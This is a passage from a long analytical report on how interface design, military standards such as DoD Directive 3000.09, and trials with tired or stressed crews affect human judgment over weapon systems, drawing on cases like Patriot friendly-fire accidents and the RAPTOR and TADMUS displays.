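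The engineer Kim Vicente made this map the first of five phases of analysis. In the second, the analyst works out what has to be done, such as deciding whether a track is hostile, and in the third, the different ways of doing it. The fourth covers who does which part, and the fifth covers what people can perceive and work out under those conditions.

### One picture instead of five numbers

Ecological interface design, which Rasmussen and Vicente developed from this analysis, makes the limits on the work visible so that an operator can see a problem without calculating. It distinguishes three kinds of behaviour. A driver steers by practised skill, stops at a red light by rule, and plans a route to an unfamiliar town by reasoning. Skill and rules take less effort than reasoning, so the designer supports them by letting operators act directly on objects on the screen and by giving each limit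 its own visible form. The display also shows the connections in the hierarchy to help operators when they have to reason.

Suppose a loitering munition is 30 seconds from hitting a truck, and the truck is driving at 10 metres a second towards a clinic. The rules forbid strikes within a protected area around the clinic, drawn wide enough to allow for the blast. A conventional station might show five fields:

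| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| **Time to impact** | 30 s |
| **Last useful abort** | 6 s before impact |
| **Target speed** | 10 m/s |
| **Target to protected area** | 250 m |
| **Width of camera view** | 105 m |

These numbers mean that the munition would hit the truck 50 m inside the protected area, since the truck will travel 300 m in the 30 seconds before impact. None of them looks alarming, because the truck is still well outside the area. If the operator waits to see whether the truck crosses the edge, it will be too late to abort, because the truck will cross after 25 seconds and the last useful moment to abort comes after 24.

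An ecological display would draw all this along the road. It would shade the protected area and mark two points ahead of the truck, one at 300 m, where the munition would hit it, and one at 240 m, where the truck will be when the operator can no longer abort. The operator would see at once that the impact point is inside the shaded area and the abort point is just before that area, so the decision has to be made before the truck reaches the edge. An outline would show the ground the camera covers, which extends only about 52 m ahead of the truck, so the operator has not yet seen the place where the warhead would explode.

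The operator can also see from the picture what else might work, such as striking within 25 seconds or waiting until the truck has left the area. If jamming adds 2.5 seconds to the link delay, the abort mark moves 25 m closer to the truck, so the operator doesn't need a separate procedure for slow links.

I would make one exception to the rule about acting directly on the screen. If an operator could redirect a munition by dragging its impact mark, a slip of the hand could put the mark on a house. Dragging could instead propose a new aim point, which the operator would confirm with a separate action.

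### Warships and a choice of aircraft

Burns, Bryant and Chalmers (2005), in *Boundary, Purpose, and Values in Work-Domain Models*, mapped command and control on Canada's Halifax-class frigates in what they believed was the most extensive such analysis of naval work. A nuclear plant is almost a closed system, but according to Naikar and colleagues, Burns and her co-authors found a naval system's boundaries very hard to define and advised making the analysis as broad as possible. The *Gettysburg* accident supports that advice, because an analysis limited to the cruiser would have left out the aircraft carrier, whose crew knew which jets were still in the air.

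Two analysts might also describe the same ship differently. *Validating Methods in Cognitive Engineering* compared two analyses of similar naval combat vessels, made over similar periods, and found them alike in scope and content. This is mildly reassuring, but it covers only one pair of models, compared by the people who made them. *A Smarter Common Operational Picture* applies the same hierarchy to the map that allied navies share, and proposes extending it to show what friendly, neutral and hostile units might do next. This work is good evidence that analysts can describe a warship in these terms, but a display based on a thorough description can still be poor.

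Australia used the method to help choose an airborne early-warning aircraft. Three bidders were competing to supply it in mid-1999, and Kopp (1999), in *Wedgetail*, expected it to be the most expensive and complex platform Australia's forces had ever operated. Naikar and Sanderson used the hierarchy to evaluate the bids.

Naikar and colleagues explain the approach using the example of a home renovation. The top three levels describe what the owners need, the bottom two describe the proposed design, and the analyst traces the effect of each design feature upwards. In an early-warning aircraft, a radar that updates its tracks slowly would track fast targets less well, so fighters would get less warning. A checklist might record only that the radar had missed its specification. The analysts could also work mainly from documents, which is important before the aircraft is built. They later reused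 the model to design the crew's team structure and to plan tests.

A case study cannot show whether an ordinary evaluation would have ranked the bids the same way, so *Integrated System Design* is too generous in counting this one among the detailed industrial case studies that demonstrate the method's value. Naikar accepts that these industrial uses have not been evaluated empirically.

### RAPTOR against a conventional display

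RAPTOR is a prototype display for army battalion commanders, based on design concepts by Kevin Bennett of Wright State University. It doesn't control a weapon, but researchers have tested it in a controlled experiment with experienced officers. A map shows units and terrain, and a timeline below it shows what each unit should be doing. Bars show how much fuel, ammunition and other resources remain. Each company's symbol takes the colour of its scarcest resource, so the symbol for a company with full ammunition but 60% of its fuel turns red. A graph compares the actual balance of forces with the planned one, so a commander can see when the battle is departing from the plan.

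*Raptor* (Hall, 2009), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, compared it with a display modelled on the Army's existing system, in which users open menus and read text reports. Sixteen officers took part, 15 of whom had combat experience in Iraq or Afghanistan. Each officer used one of the two displays to command a simulated battalion in a 25-minute attack and a 25-minute raid. The table gives the averages.

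| Measure | Conventional display | RAPTOR |
|---|---|---|
| **Time to complete a situation report** | 363 s | 198 s |
| **Correct entries in the report, out of 22** | 11.9 | 21.5 |
| **Time to answer a critical question once the information was available** | 108 s | 38 s |
| **Critical questions answered correctly, out of 4** | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| **Time to choose a plan at the decision point** | 94 s | 81 s |
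| **Workload, from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high)** | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| **Times the officer looked up the written orders** | 6.3 | 0.4 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the time to choose a plan, and no officer chose a wrong plan with either display. Hall, Shattuck and Bennett (2012), in *Evaluation of an Ecological Interface Design for Military Command and Control*, call RAPTOR "dramatically more effective", which is fair for finding and reporting information. With only eight officers in each group, chance could easily hide a modest difference in decision time, but it is very unlikely to explain why one group's reports were nearly perfect and the other's were half right.

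The cause of the improvement is less clear. RAPTOR added up each unit's resources automatically, while officers with the conventional display had to open the reports one by one and do the sums themselves. Some drew their own tables on notepaper. A plain table of running totals might have produced much of the improvement without the graphics. The comparison also came from people with a stake in the design, since Bennett co-wrote the 2012 article and Lawrence Shattuck, who had published on RAPTOR with Bennett, supervised the thesis.

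Hall also asked the officers how accurate they thought their reports were. Those using RAPTOR estimated 94% on average and were right on 98% of entries. Those using the conventional display were right on about 54% but believed they had done much better. An officer who doesn't realise that nearly half a report is wrong has no reason to check it, so this overconfidence may matter more than the time saved.

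### Whether the benefit is greatest in unforeseen events

Supporters expect these displays to help most in situations nobody planned for. Naikar's review of controlled experiments found that people generally performed better with ecological displays than with existing ones on complex or non-routine tasks, and no worse on routine ones. People still did better with the ecological content when experimenters showed the information from both designs as plain text, so the benefit did not come only from better graphics. Adding information about purposes and functions, from the higher levels of the hierarchy, improved performance step by step.

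RAPTOR is weak support for the claim. Its large gains were in reporting the state of the battle, which is routine work for a commander. The only real decision was a choice among three prepared plans using criteria written in advance, and the display made no measurable difference to it overall. In the raid, officers with the conventional display chose faster. Hall suggests that the raid resembled the officers' recent deployments and that they may have decided early. If so, they relied on experience instead of the display in a familiar situation, which is compatible with the display mattering more in an unfamiliar one.

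A situation can also be unforeseen in two ways. Its parts may be familiar but their combination new, as in the F/A-18 accident of 2003, when a readiness order was given while a track was waiting and the system was in automatic mode. A display of how those settings affect one another could have shown the danger even if nobody had written a procedure for it. Sometimes, though, the analysis is missing the crucial fact. If displaced families camped beside the road last night and nobody has marked the place, the picture of the truck will show open ground. The display helps with the first kind of surprise but may make the second worse, because the picture seems complete to the operator.

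An experiment tends to favour the designers here, because the experimenter has to foresee any "unforeseen" event to stage it. A harder test would have outsiders choose the events after the designers had finished the display.

The evidence also comes disproportionately from process control, where flows and temperatures obey physical laws. Naikar and colleagues distinguish such physical limits from limits that depend on people's intentions and rules, and a weapon operator faces both. Physics determines how long a munition needs to turn away, so a display can show that limit reliably, but no physical law connects a truck's speed to its driver's allegiance. I therefore expect ecological displays to help operators more in judging whether an attack can still be stopped than in identifying the target.

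### Cost, bad data and missing trials

The analysis takes time and scarce expertise. Naikar and colleagues admit that it can be laborious even for experts, and that its users have mostly been its developers and people they trained. In response, they offer a nine-step method that a team can shorten, for instance by stopping after a first version based on existing documents. A large programme can also spread the effort across several uses of the model, as the Australians did. The effort makes sense for an air defence system that will serve for decades, but less for a cheap drone that its makers redesign every few months.

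A more serious objection is that an ecological display needs good sensors. Naikar lists missing, noisy and failed sensors among the unsolved problems. Suppose the truck is moving at 10 metres a second but the tracker reports 8. The display then puts the impact mark 240 m ahead, 10 m short of the protected area, and a strike that would break the rules looks permissible. The numeric fields would contain the same error, but an operator who has to calculate the distance may notice how close the result is, while a neat picture gives less cause for doubt.

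Designers can reduce this danger by showing the uncertainty on the display. If the speed could be anywhere from 8 to 12 metres a second, the impact mark becomes a bar from 240 to 360 m, most of it inside the shading. A display that relates several measurements can also help the operator detect a fault by comparing them, which a "hostile" label on the truck does not allow. For example, if the munition's reported position advances 40 m in a second while its reported speed is 60 metres a second, at least one reading is wrong.

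Hall's confidence results don't answer this objection. Officers using RAPTOR judged their own accuracy well, but they did so in a scripted simulation, and Hall describes no test with faulty data. If the fuel figures had been wrong, the officers might have been just as confident.

The usability of these displays is also in doubt. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (2014) reports that projects, including its authors' own, had raised concerns about it and led to misconceptions about the approach. Naikar found only a few cases of industry adopting these displays by 2011, and only one or two controlled experiments for each kind of system outside process control. Technology is probably not the main obstacle to adoption, since *Ecological Interface Design* (2019) describes the approach as using mature interface technologies.

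There is even less evidence for weapons. RAPTOR concerns the command of a battalion, and the Navy's decision-support display for air-defence crews is a separate design with its own trials. The truck problem would make a cheap first experiment for a weapon station. Half the operators would see the five fields and the other half would see the picture, and in some runs the tracker would report the wrong speed. Operators with the picture should do better when the data are right. The runs with the wrong speed would show whether they also approve more of the strikes they should have stopped.

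## What military standards and directives require

US rules require a weapon's displays to be understandable but leave their design to engineers. The main rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. Its main requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Lower-level engineering standards cover details such as how fast a warning light flashes and how closely programmers must check software that could kill someone.

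### Directive 3000.09

Three of the directive's rules concern the interface. It must be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by showing clearly which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. It must also provide "transparent feedback on system status" and give operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. A display that met the first rule by showing what the system would do next could have helped the officer whose readiness order launched a Patriot missile at an F/A-18 in 2003.

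The directive's rules depend on how the Pentagon classifies a weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can override it. The directive doesn't require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy, and the revision did not add such a requirement.

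The table applies these definitions to weapons like those in the accidents and in Ukraine. In a senior review, three top officials approve a weapon before development and again before it enters service.

| Weapon | Likely class | Do the interface rules apply? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Air defence battery with semi-automatic mode only** | Semi-autonomous | Yes | No |
| **The same battery with automatic mode, defending a base against missiles** | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes | No, exempt |
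| **Drone that follows a target the operator locked onto** | Semi-autonomous | Yes | No |
| **Drone that picks its own target in an area** | Autonomous | Yes | Yes |
| **Drone the operator steers by hand until impact** | Probably outside the directive | No | No |
| **Software that only suggests targets** | Probably outside the directive | No | No |

The exemption in the second row changes who checks a weapon's interface. Officials in a senior review must verify that the interface meets the three rules before the weapon enters service. A Patriot-type system must meet the same rules, but the military service that buys it does the checking.

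The word "intended" is also open to interpretation. The directive counts some munitions that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if tactics and procedures make the seeker likely to find only the operator's chosen targets. A weapon's class can therefore depend on both how crews use it and what its software can do. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions rather than replacing them.

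### When the link fails

The Department of Defense (2012) version of the directive explicitly required that, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost its communications link, it engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The 2023 version has no separate rule of this kind, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon keeps much of the old requirement, since a weapon designed to pick new targets when its link fails does not meet that definition.

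The current text also requires, more broadly, that testing and training give enough confidence that a weapon will complete its attack within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't do so, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator. A weapon without a communications link can't get more input, so it may continue inside those limits but must stop once outside them. The protection therefore depends on the limits someone set before launch, and an area limit covering a whole district would do little to protect the people there.

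### What the tests must cover

The directive requires realistic trials against an adaptive enemy and analysis of unexpected behaviour. After later software changes, testers must check that critical safety features still work. The Pentagon's test director can also order tests of each new operating state, and a new test of the whole system if the possible transitions between states have changed.

Mode confusion causes harm when a system changes from one state to another. Patriot's two modes and two launcher settings make four states and 12 possible changes between them, one of which fired the missile in the F/A-18 accident. A system with ten two-position settings has 1,024 states and more than a million possible changes, so testers have to choose which ones to try. The directive doesn't set a number of trials or a maximum error rate.

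### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requiring a review every year after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, and the latest version known to be public is still the one from January 2023.

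Future rules will probably impose fewer restraints. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes an earlier order that required AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models and implied that the Pentagon would reassess its previous limits. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, objected to the short timetable in a letter to the defence secretary. He argued that weaker safeguards or reviews would risk friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an ally might respond to such an accident by closing its bases to US forces. An adversary could try to cause an accident for that reason. According to his office, Gallego also asked how the new text will prevent friendly fire from AI-enabled systems.

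Members of Congress have also proposed rules. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. An amendment published by the House Armed Services Committee (2026) would make the defence secretary revise the policy on testing autonomous systems. It would also allow waivers of its main requirement only after a report on how the military would monitor the weapon and limit harm from errors. The House amendment would probably do more to improve interfaces, because the military could satisfy a guarantee of human authority by having someone approve whatever the screen shows.

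By law, Congress's defence committees must be told within 30 days about any waiver under the directive, including the reason and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. The directive allows only the senior review to be waived, so an urgently needed weapon must still meet the three interface rules, but it can reach soldiers before any senior official has verified that it does. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit waivers and conduct its reviews openly.

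### From a phrase to a pass mark

Four further documents help engineers turn the directive's words into something they can build. An engineer might, for example, have to apply the requirement for "transparent feedback on system status" to a command centre that supervises several missile batteries.

DoDI 5000.95, a 2022 instruction, makes human systems integration part of managing a weapons programme, so that someone plans and pays for the work before the design is fixed. Human systems integration is the part of weapon development that fits equipment, crew numbers, training and procedures to human abilities.

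MIL-STD-46855 sets out a human-engineering process in which the contractor divides the work between people and machines, analyses the tasks left to people, uses the results in the design and then tests the design. For example, an analysis of the order "bring your launchers to ready" should show that the officer giving it needs to know each battery's mode, the status of its launchers and whether a track is already waiting.

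MIL-STD-882, the system safety standard that the directive cites, covers the hazard. Engineers normally rate a hazard by its severity and probability, but the probability that a piece of software will fail is very hard to estimate. The standard's E version therefore classifies software by how much control it has:

| Software's control over the hazard | Checks if the accident could kill |
|---|---|
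| **It acts, and nobody can step in safely** | Requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety tests |
| **It acts, but leaves time for an independent safeguard** | The same |
| **Someone else must complete its command, and independent back-ups exist** | The same, without the analysis of code |

Patriot's semi-automatic mode resembles the bottom row, because an operator has to authorise the launch. Counting that operator as a safeguard can therefore reduce checking of the software. That reduction is hard to justify if the operator relies on a label from the same software to decide, as the crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 did.

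The safety standard also ranks remedies. Engineers should remove a hazard through design if they can, then reduce it, then add safety devices, then warnings, and rely on procedures and training last. For example, a control that prevents a readiness order from launching anything ranks above a warning about the current mode, which ranks above training operators on the modes.

MIL-STD-1472 covers displays and controls, including label size, colour meanings and ways to prevent accidental operation. A flashing warning light, for example, should flash three to five times a second. An inspector can check many of these criteria with simple instruments. If a specification calls for characters that span at least 16 minutes of arc, a common minimum, characters on a screen 70 cm away must be at least 3.3 mm high.

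The next table follows the requirement through to a test.

| Source | What it contributes | Where the pass mark comes from |
|---|---|---|
| **Directive 3000.09** | Transparent feedback on status | There isn't one |
| **Task analysis (46855)** | Mode, launcher status and waiting tracks belong on one display | The analyst's judgment |
| **Hazard analysis (882)** | Readying launchers in automatic mode can kill, so the software needs the strictest checks | The standard's categories |
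| **Display criteria (1472)** | Legible labels, consistent colours, a visible warning | The standard |
| **The programme's specification** | More than 95% of trained officers correctly predict, within three seconds, what the next command will do | The programme, if it sets one |

The standard measures do not fully cover the last row. They can show that an officer is able to read the word "AUTO", but not that the officer will remember under pressure what it means for the next order. The 95% and three-second figures are illustrative, and a programme would have to justify its own.

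Testing such a figure also takes many trials. If officers predict correctly with probability *p*, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is *p*^*n*. To be 95% confident that *p* is above 0.95, testers need 59 correct answers in a row, and for *p* above 0.99 they need 299. The safety standard's example figures put an "improbable" accident below one in a million, and showing that would take about three million error-free trials. The answers must be independent, so asking six officers the same ten questions is not as good as running 60 separate trials. A programme can realistically show that a display isn't badly confusing, but it can't prove by trials alone that confusion will almost never kill anyone.

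### Britain and NATO

Britain's main rule is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI. It applies the ministry's ethical principles to AI throughout defence and makes named senior officers responsible for them. Because it governs AI rather than weapons, it would cover software that suggests targets, which the US directive probably does not. It is less clear whether JSP 936 covers a weapon that sorts tracks by fixed rules, as Patriot did in 2003, because it applies only if those rules count as AI. The US directive covers such a weapon either way.

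British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, a phrase as flexible as the American one. Defence Standard 00-251 is closer in purpose to MIL-STD-46855. It sets requirements for a contractor's human-factors work and for the finished system, which the ministry can write into a contract. Like its American counterparts, it gives more guidance on process than on deciding how often an operator may be wrong.

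In *Autonomous military targeting*, published in November, Overton (2026) criticised Britain's plans for autonomous targeting, raising concerns about human control, the risk to civilians and the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. Overton writes for Action on Armed Violence, a campaign group. The complaint about records bears directly on compliance, because a ministry that doesn't record whom its strikes harm can't tell whether an interface that passed its tests is leading operators to hit the wrong people.

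NATO's guidance is more general. Its 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI include "governability", which covers appropriate interaction between people and machines and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The US directive lists almost the same principle. Neither specifies how quickly a system must respond to a command to stop.

NATO's APP-6 standard gives friendly, hostile, neutral and unknown tracks different shapes and colours, and it includes intermediate identities such as "suspect" and "assumed friend". Crews from different countries can therefore read one another's displays. But each force decides how much evidence it needs before marking a track as hostile.

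### Twenty years of assessments on Patriot

Patriot is a good test of whether compliance protects operators' judgment, because the Army had been running MANPRINT, its human systems integration programme, for most of the two decades before the 2003 accidents. After the accidents, an Army manager for the system asked how so much assessment had missed the problems. Hawley reviewed the available assessments and test reports to find out.

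The early assessments dealt with what Hawley calls "1472 issues", such as controls, displays and symbols, and relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews with expert users. He doesn't object to that focus or those methods, but he criticizes assessors for still doing much the same thing years later, after upgrades had turned operators from controllers into supervisors of a largely automatic system. The documents he reviewed contain no discussion of whether people could supervise it effectively or how much expertise they would need.

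Questionnaires were unlikely to reveal this, because operators who are new to a function "don't know what they don't know". For example, an operator can truthfully answer that a missile symbol is easy to read even when it marks a friendly jet.

Earlier tests had begun to show many of the human errors that appeared in 2003, but the people running the programme usually dismissed them as isolated training matters to fix later, and most were never fixed. This reversed the safety standard's order of remedies, which puts training last. Everyone also assumed that operators would make up for the software's known mistakes in classifying tracks, but no test checked this. The Army's test system treated soldiers' performance as a "supportability" issue, not as part of the weapon's performance.

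The pattern continued after the accidents. Before a test of new Patriot software in 2006, the crews completed their training events without reaching the required standard. Testers then rewrote many of the test events to work around what the crews couldn't do. Hawley uses an auditors' term, "hollow test", for a trial that adds no useful knowledge about the system. He reports enormous pressure on the human-factors team to support the software's release with a promise of later fixes. The rules made this easier because, although the programme manager had to produce a plan to correct any equipment fault that evaluators found, evaluators had no authority to demand a similar plan from the commands responsible for training.

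Hawley's review covers only the Patriot, and he acknowledges the risk of hindsight bias, since he knew the outcome when he read the files. But he is criticising his own profession, which makes his account more credible than a defence of it would be. The danger was also known at the time. The *Vincennes* shootdown and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had prompted wide discussion of how people supervise complex systems, yet the Patriot assessments mention neither.

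The 2023 directive would deal with part of this. It requires the services to certify that operators have trained to exercise judgment, and to keep reviewing that training. It also requires monitoring for changes in the design or the operating environment that call for new tests. But Patriot changed gradually, and each upgrade may have looked too small to prompt a new analysis of the operator's job. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) recommends, among other remedies, oversight throughout a system's life. For Patriot, that would have meant repeating the task analysis every few years, even when the symbols had stayed the same.

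### Flexible words or numbers

The best argument for a word like "appropriate" is that it has to cover a wide range of weapons. Requiring that operators have at least 60 seconds to decide would rule out many missile defences, yet a bored operator watching a slow drone could meet that requirement without exercising any judgment. Fixed numbers also go out of date, and designers may meet them without making the weapon safer. CSIS reported that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 revision, called the directive's basic approach sound. Experts told Breaking Defense that the revision made the approval process clearer without imposing major new limits.

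A weapon can hardly fail the "appropriate" standard. Hawley's team found in 2006 that an assessor who thinks an interface is dangerous needs something specific to cite when a programme is late and its managers want approval. The directive does provide for measurable standards. It makes the Pentagon's research chief responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" and for producing "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that don't use AI. Outsiders can't easily judge how far this work has gone because, as DefenseScoop notes, the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

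Hawley's review suggests that the choice of measure matters more than whether there is one. Patriot could have passed many tests of legibility. It would have had much more trouble meeting a limit on how often a trained crew and its software together fired at friendly aircraft in scenarios new to the crew. Such a limit needs a second one on missed attackers, because a crew can avoid every friendly-fire error by never shooting. The directive similarly defines minimising failures as reaching an acceptable level of risk while still carrying out the mission. Some qualities, such as how far operators trust the system, are harder to specify this way, though Army researchers have tried to measure trust.

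The directive can keep its flexible wording if each programme has to set and explain its own limits for false alarms and misses before testing starts. A programme that set its limits afterwards could choose them to fit its crews' test results.

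## Trials with trained crews and under stress

Evaluators who set limits on false alarms and misses before a test must also decide whom to test. Rested volunteers in a quiet room may stay within limits that a missile crew would exceed in its fifteenth hour on duty. Trials with soldiers, sailors and police come closer to the conditions in which operators have shot down friendly aircraft. But these trials are small, and equipment faults or poor preparation have spoiled parts of several.

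### Tiredness, threat and the decision to fire

Sleep loss can impair a soldier's choice of target without impairing aim. *The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers*, a review, describes an experiment by Smith and colleagues (2019) in which 15 soldiers did a demanding friend-or-foe shooting task after normal sleep, then after one and two nights with only two hours allowed for sleep. They made more errors after the first short night and again after the second, but their accuracy in hitting foes did not change significantly, so an ordinary firing-range test would not have revealed the problem.

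Mental fatigue seems to have a similar effect. *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance* reports that fatigue worsened soldiers' decisions in a simulated shooting task without significantly changing their accuracy. Overall, soldiers fired in about 40% of the cases where they should have held fire, and even those who were not mentally tired did badly. The researchers attribute the errors partly to repetition, because most targets in the task called for a shot. Drills in which nearly every track is hostile could give a missile crew the same habit of firing.

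Experience may give people some protection against the effects of sleep loss. *Caffeine improves reaction time, vigilance and logical reasoning* cites earlier work in which sleep loss reduced the live-fire accuracy of conventional troops but not of Special Forces. In the paper's own experiment, caffeine made no difference to friend-or-foe decisions, so it is not a proven remedy for the errors that matter most here.

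These experiments varied tiredness, not danger, so they do not establish how much the fear of being shot increases false alarms or reduces misses. Police research gives one reason to expect a person under threat to fire on weaker evidence. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* describes an experiment in which suspects took an average of 360 milliseconds to raise a lowered gun and shoot, while officers whose guns were already aimed took 380 milliseconds to shoot back. An officer who waits for the gun to move will, on average, fire 20 milliseconds after the suspect. Missile crews have longer to respond, but sometimes less than ten seconds, and a crew that believes a missile is about to hit its radar may feel much the same pressure.

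*Heart rate of fire* analysed 410 runs of realistic simulations in which at least one person was not hostile, and found that the rate of false alarms also varied with the type of scenario. False alarms occurred in about 20% of the runs in two types of scenario, but in only 6% of the runs in "fluid hostility" scenarios. Shooters who expect people's behaviour to change may keep checking it, although the lower figure rests on four false alarms in 68 runs. Because these rates compare types of scenario, they do not show whether frightened shooters raise more false alarms than calm ones.

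Training people where to look seems to help. The police cadets in *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* made better decisions in live-fire scenarios after training in gaze control and visual attention. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, reports that when elite officers correctly shot an armed suspect, the share of their gaze on the object in the suspect's hand had risen from 18% to 71% as the encounter developed. For a weapon display, this suggests putting the most informative evidence, such as a track's altitude trend, where the operator is already looking.

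Errors made by tired people can have causes other than fatigue. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, recounts a mistake made 20 hours into a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. The platoon's snipers reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, they engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. A rested officer would probably have given the same order, because every report agreed. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but opposes letting a machine make the decision.

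### Drone operators at the end of a long day

*Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022) describes an Army experiment that tested how tired operators respond to a target aid. The 22 participants were qualified drone operators, most of whom arrived after a duty day of more than 12 hours. Each spent an hour in the Army's simulator searching a busy civilian area for an important target. Meanwhile, the aid reported possible armoured vehicles, and the operator had to confirm or reject each report before it disappeared. The aid was 90% accurate for half the operators and 70% accurate for the rest.

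Two standard questionnaires showed no significant difference in trust between the groups, but operators with the better aid were more willing to say they would believe it over themselves when uncertain. The gap in trust between the groups grew with fatigue, from 0.4 points among the least tired operators to 1.4 among those in the middle and 5.0 among the most tired. Wilson and colleagues conclude that tired operators pay more attention to an aid's accuracy, perhaps because checking a poor aid adds to their work.

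That would be good news for designers, since the usual worry is that tired people accept a machine's output without question. But the evidence is thin. Splitting 22 people by aid and by three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four in each group on average. The operators also rated their fatigue after the mission, so an hour with an unreliable aid may have tired some of them. And trust is only an indirect measure of whether tired operators confirmed the right vehicles, which is the result that matters.

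The study also shows how hard it is to recruit operators. Wilson and colleagues wanted 34, but the pandemic interrupted recruitment. They also tried to recruit rested operators for comparison, but none would give up their one free day of the week.

### The Navy's display for commanders under pressure

After the *Vincennes* accident, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the programme's prototype display for a ship's captain and tactical action officer, the two people who decide whether to fire.

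The researchers began by studying how experienced officers make decisions. In 87% of the exchanges about what was happening, officers matched events to ones they had seen before, and in only 12% they built a new explanation. Matching is fast, but it can make a first impression hard to revise. In simulated missions, experienced crews periodically lost track of the situation, and several of their errors resembled those on the *Vincennes*. The table pairs these errors with the parts of the display that address them.

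| Error in the baseline tests | What the display added |
|---|---|
| **Confusing track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033** | A row of buttons for the most important tracks, each showing identity and movement |
| **Remembering a climbing aircraft as descending** | An arrow for the altitude trend, and a plot of past height and range |
| **Keeping an early judgment despite new information** | Lists of the evidence for and against it, and of what it assumes |
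| **Crediting an action to the wrong track** | A timeline of planned actions for the selected track, with completed ones marked |

The third row is the most unusual. For the Iranian airliner, such a list might have shown the take-off from a shared military airfield and the radio silence as evidence of a threat, and the climb and civilian IFF replies as evidence against one. Treating the aircraft as a threat would also have meant assuming that it carried a weapon, which a crew could ask a friendly aircraft to check. The designers deliberately left the decision with the officers and filtered out as little data as possible.

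Eight expert teams tested an earlier version of the display in a simulator. Each team ran four scenarios, two with its usual displays alone and two with the prototype added. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous tracks arriving in a short time. Every team used both setups, and the researchers varied the order, so differences in skill between teams could not explain the results.

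Teams using the prototype exchanged significantly fewer messages asking each other to clarify the situation, identified significantly more of the critical contacts early, and took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats. Observers who checked once a minute found the officers attending to the prototype 66% of the time.

This is the best evidence from any of these trials that a display can help trained crews under time pressure. It is weaker evidence that a display reduces mistaken attacks. A crew that acts against more real threats misses fewer of them, but it could do this by becoming readier to act against everyone, and the paper's summary of results gives no rate of attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft. Morrison and colleagues also lacked the resources to test each part of the display separately, so the altitude arrow may account for most of the benefit or none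 of it. Officers disliked one part, a set of coloured squares comparing a track with known threats, and the designers dropped it.

The programme's last experiment was to combine the display with training. Johnston, Paris and Smith set out the plan in 1999 in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*. Eight six-person teams of naval officers would have the display and about five and a half hours of training, and eight other teams would have neither. Five earlier teams had used the display without the training, so their results can help to roughly separate the two effects.

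The training focused on a problem that students often mishandled. The scenarios' rules required a crew to check that an approaching aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it. In the Persian Gulf, a hostile aircraft could be close enough to release a weapon before leaving that airspace. Instructors could pause a replay at that moment and have the team plan what to do next time. Johnston and colleagues, writing after four teams had finished, also report that getting observers to score teams consistently had been a major challenge.

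### Live ammunition and a fallible rifle aid

*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* tested aid reliability on a firing range instead of in a laboratory. Twelve military police soldiers wore goggles that let through different amounts of light and fired live rounds at friendly and enemy targets from a rifle fitted with an identification aid. The aid was either 100% or 60% reliable. Judging from the statistics, there appears to have been a third condition, probably a rifle with no aid.

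Vision, like reliability, significantly affected how many friendly targets the soldiers engaged. The published test statistics allow a comparison of the two. If *F* is the test statistic and *a* and *b* are its degrees of freedom, the share of the remaining variation that a factor explains is

*aF* / (*aF* + *b*).

For reliability, *F* is 38.5 with 2 and 22 degrees of freedom, which gives a share of 78%. For vision, *F* is 8.2 and the share is 43%. These shares tend to be too high in small samples, but the aid's reliability clearly mattered a great deal, even to trained soldiers with real weapons. Reliability and vision also interacted, so the effect of an unreliable aid depended on how well the soldier could see.

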